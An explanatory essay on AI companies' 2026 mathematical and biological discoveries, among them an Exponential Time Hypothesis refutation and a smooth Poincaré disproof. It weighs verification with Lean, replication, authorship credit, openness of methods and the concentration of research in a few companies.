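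People still have to read the theorem's statement, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless, and check that the author has not added a convenient assumption. This is far less work than reading the whole proof, which can run to many thousands of lines.

According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and the result appeared in six papers dated December 4. The conjecture held that any four-dimensional space that can be stretched continuously into an ordinary sphere of that dimension can also be matched to it smoothly, with no creases or corners. The papers construct "exotic" spheres for which no smooth match exists. Because the proof checker Lean confirms the main result, mathematicians can accept a discovery that OpenAI made entirely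 in-house with a model they cannot use.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October brought in a second company. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true-or-false choices satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. With n choices there are 2ⁿ combinations. Clever methods avoid trying them all, but computer scientists believed that the time needed must still grow exponentially, at least as fast as

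**2^(δ·n), for some fixed δ greater than zero**

A method refutes the hypothesis if its exponent becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n as n grows. An exponent of n divided by its logarithm is one example. With 1,024 choices, that gives about 2¹⁰² steps instead of 2¹⁰²⁴, which is still far too many for any computer. The refutation matters mostly for theory, because many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis.

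OpenAI released its refutation on October 26, as *The New York Times* reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

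Lean can confirm the theorem, but not that date, whether humans helped, or whether a model used an idea that a mathematician had typed into a conversation. A dated deposit or an audit would be as useful here as in biology.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

On September 11, 2026, before either of these results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, September 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

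Mathematicians value hard problems partly for what they learn while failing to solve them. Work on Fermat's Last Theorem helped create modern algebraic number theory long before anyone had a proof. If a model produces an answer that nobody can follow, mathematicians stop doing that work on the problem and gain little from the answer.

However, an answer can be useful before anyone understands it. Computer scientists who relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis needed to know that it was false. The simpler proofs that followed within days also suggest that a machine's solution can help people begin to understand a result, at least when the company publishes the whole solution.

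The medallists' argument seems strongest as a criticism of incentives. A company gets publicity when it announces a solution, so it has less reason to spend a year explaining it. University mathematicians earn respect for good explanations, so they are natural partners for that work. AI companies also support work closer to what the medallists want. For example, Matthew Schwartz, a guest author on Anthropic's science pages, used Claude to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations that he applies in several scientific fields with experts in those fields.

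### Who signs the paper?

About half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI by late November 2026, according to *Quanta Magazine*'s *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

Anthropic doesn't always do this. The ART preprint has "Autonomous AI agents discover" in its title, but its six authors are all human employees. Biology journals generally don't accept AI systems as authors, because authors must answer for mistakes. Patent law also requires a human inventor, so a company that gives Claude all the credit for a molecule could weaken its patent.

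Publishing under a company's name alone hides the people who chose the problem and checked the answer, and they may need published work to get their next job. Listing only people can exaggerate what they did. A statement of who set the question, who proposed the idea and who checked the result would be more informative than any list of names, especially with the prompts and logs attached.

In a partnership, young university scientists depend on being named as authors, so the partners should agree on authorship before they start. Mestre's team had no such agreement because it was only a customer. Scientists usually credit a discovery to whoever publishes it first, which favours an AI company that can go from a search to a preprint in months.

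### Biology still needs a second laboratory

No program can check ART the way Lean checks a proof. An outsider can confirm that the repeats are in the DNA and recalculate the 8% figure from the published data, but someone has to make the enzyme and test it with the RNAs to find out whether it works.

Papers often leave out details needed to repeat their experiments. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021), Errington and colleagues describe trying to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer papers. They finished 50, from 23 of the papers. None of the papers had enough detail to design a repeat without asking the original scientists. The effects measured in the repeats were typically 85% smaller than the originals. Most of the papers came from universities, so the problem is not limited to companies, but a company has further reasons to withhold a protocol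 or a cell line.

The computer work can also be difficult to repeat. Outsiders need Anthropic's approval to use the Mythos models for biology. For a later project, Anthropic used an "internal research Claude model" to design small proteins that attach to scorpion toxins. Another laboratory can test such a protein if it has the sequence, but it can't rerun the design because only Anthropic has the model.

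Outside laboratories checked Claude's earlier protein binders under contract. This is a useful test but weaker than independent replication, because Anthropic chose the laboratories and the questions. The Copenhagen team may be best placed to do the next ART experiments, since it has studied the same genes for years. If it publishes its own data, researchers can at least compare the two sets of results.

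### What outsiders receive

A correct result is of limited use to people who cannot get at it. The table compares what they receive in four cases.

| What the company does | What outsiders learn | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the result, data and code | Enough to check the work and build on it | Anything, unless a patent or licence forbids it |
| Patents the invention | A description, usually 18 months after the application | Read it, but generally not make or sell the invention without permission for about 20 years |
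| Withholds the method | That a result exists, and perhaps how to protect themselves | Take precautions or try to rediscover it |
| Negotiates access | Whatever the agreement covers | Use the tool on the company's terms, for as long as the agreement lasts |

The companies have withheld their methods for finding weaknesses in encryption, where publication could help attackers. Most science poses no such danger, and secrecy mainly protects a commercial lead. Patents are better for outsiders than secrecy because outsiders can at least read them. The Bell Labs case suggests that free licences help outsiders even more, especially young and small companies.

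A company can also publish only part of its work. Google DeepMind released the code for the second version of AlphaFold in 2021 and later put more than 200 million predicted protein structures online for free. When it published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, it withheld the code and instead offered a website with limits on its use. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. DeepMind released the code that November, for non-commercial use only. It had developed the new version with Isomorphic Labs, which uses it to look for drugs, so DeepMind had more to lose by releasing the code than in 2021.

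Under a 2025 agreement with the UK government, DeepMind gives British scientists priority access to several of its scientific models. Public money and a national research system gave the government bargaining power. The scientists can use tools they could not build, but they do not own them, and scientists in countries without an agreement have to wait or go without. Anthropic's agreement with the Allen Institute is narrower because it serves one institute's own areas of research, though anything the institute publishes would reach everyone.

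### Does research become concentrated in a few companies?

AI research has already moved towards industry. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. About 70% of new American PhDs in AI went to industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. If other sciences come to depend on the same models, a few companies could influence which questions scientists can afford to study.

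The cost of computing is part of the problem. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave Claude up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for one 48-hour protein-design session, the equivalent of about 260 chips running throughout. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would cost up to $37,500. Few university groups could pay that every week, though many could pay it once.

Access to models may become a smaller obstacle over time. In late 2026, the best models that anyone can download were only months behind the best ones available to the public, and a small laboratory can now do work that used to require a large team. Universities have a harder time replacing staff who leave for companies, or getting the records of failed experiments that companies keep.

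AI companies can answer that they add to science by paying for work that others neglect. Anthropic's drug programme does target diseases that drug makers find unprofitable, and its money probably lets some projects start without waiting for a grant. The evidence so far is limited, since neither of its muscular dystrophy treatments has reached a patient. Patients would benefit from a good drug whatever the motive, but if the programme is partly marketing, as R&D World suspects, it could end when it is no longer useful as marketing.

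Neglected work doesn't require a company to own the laboratory either. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit founded in 2003, has no laboratories of its own and works through universities, drug makers and contractors. It developed fexinidazole, the first all-pill treatment for sleeping sickness, with the French drug maker Sanofi, which donates the drug.

Both claims can be true, because a company can pay for neglected research and still control too much of what other scientists need. How much others benefit depends largely on the company's terms. If Anthropic published its failed experiments and promised cheap licences for any drug from these programmes, other scientists and patients would gain even if the company later lost interest. It has not announced such terms.
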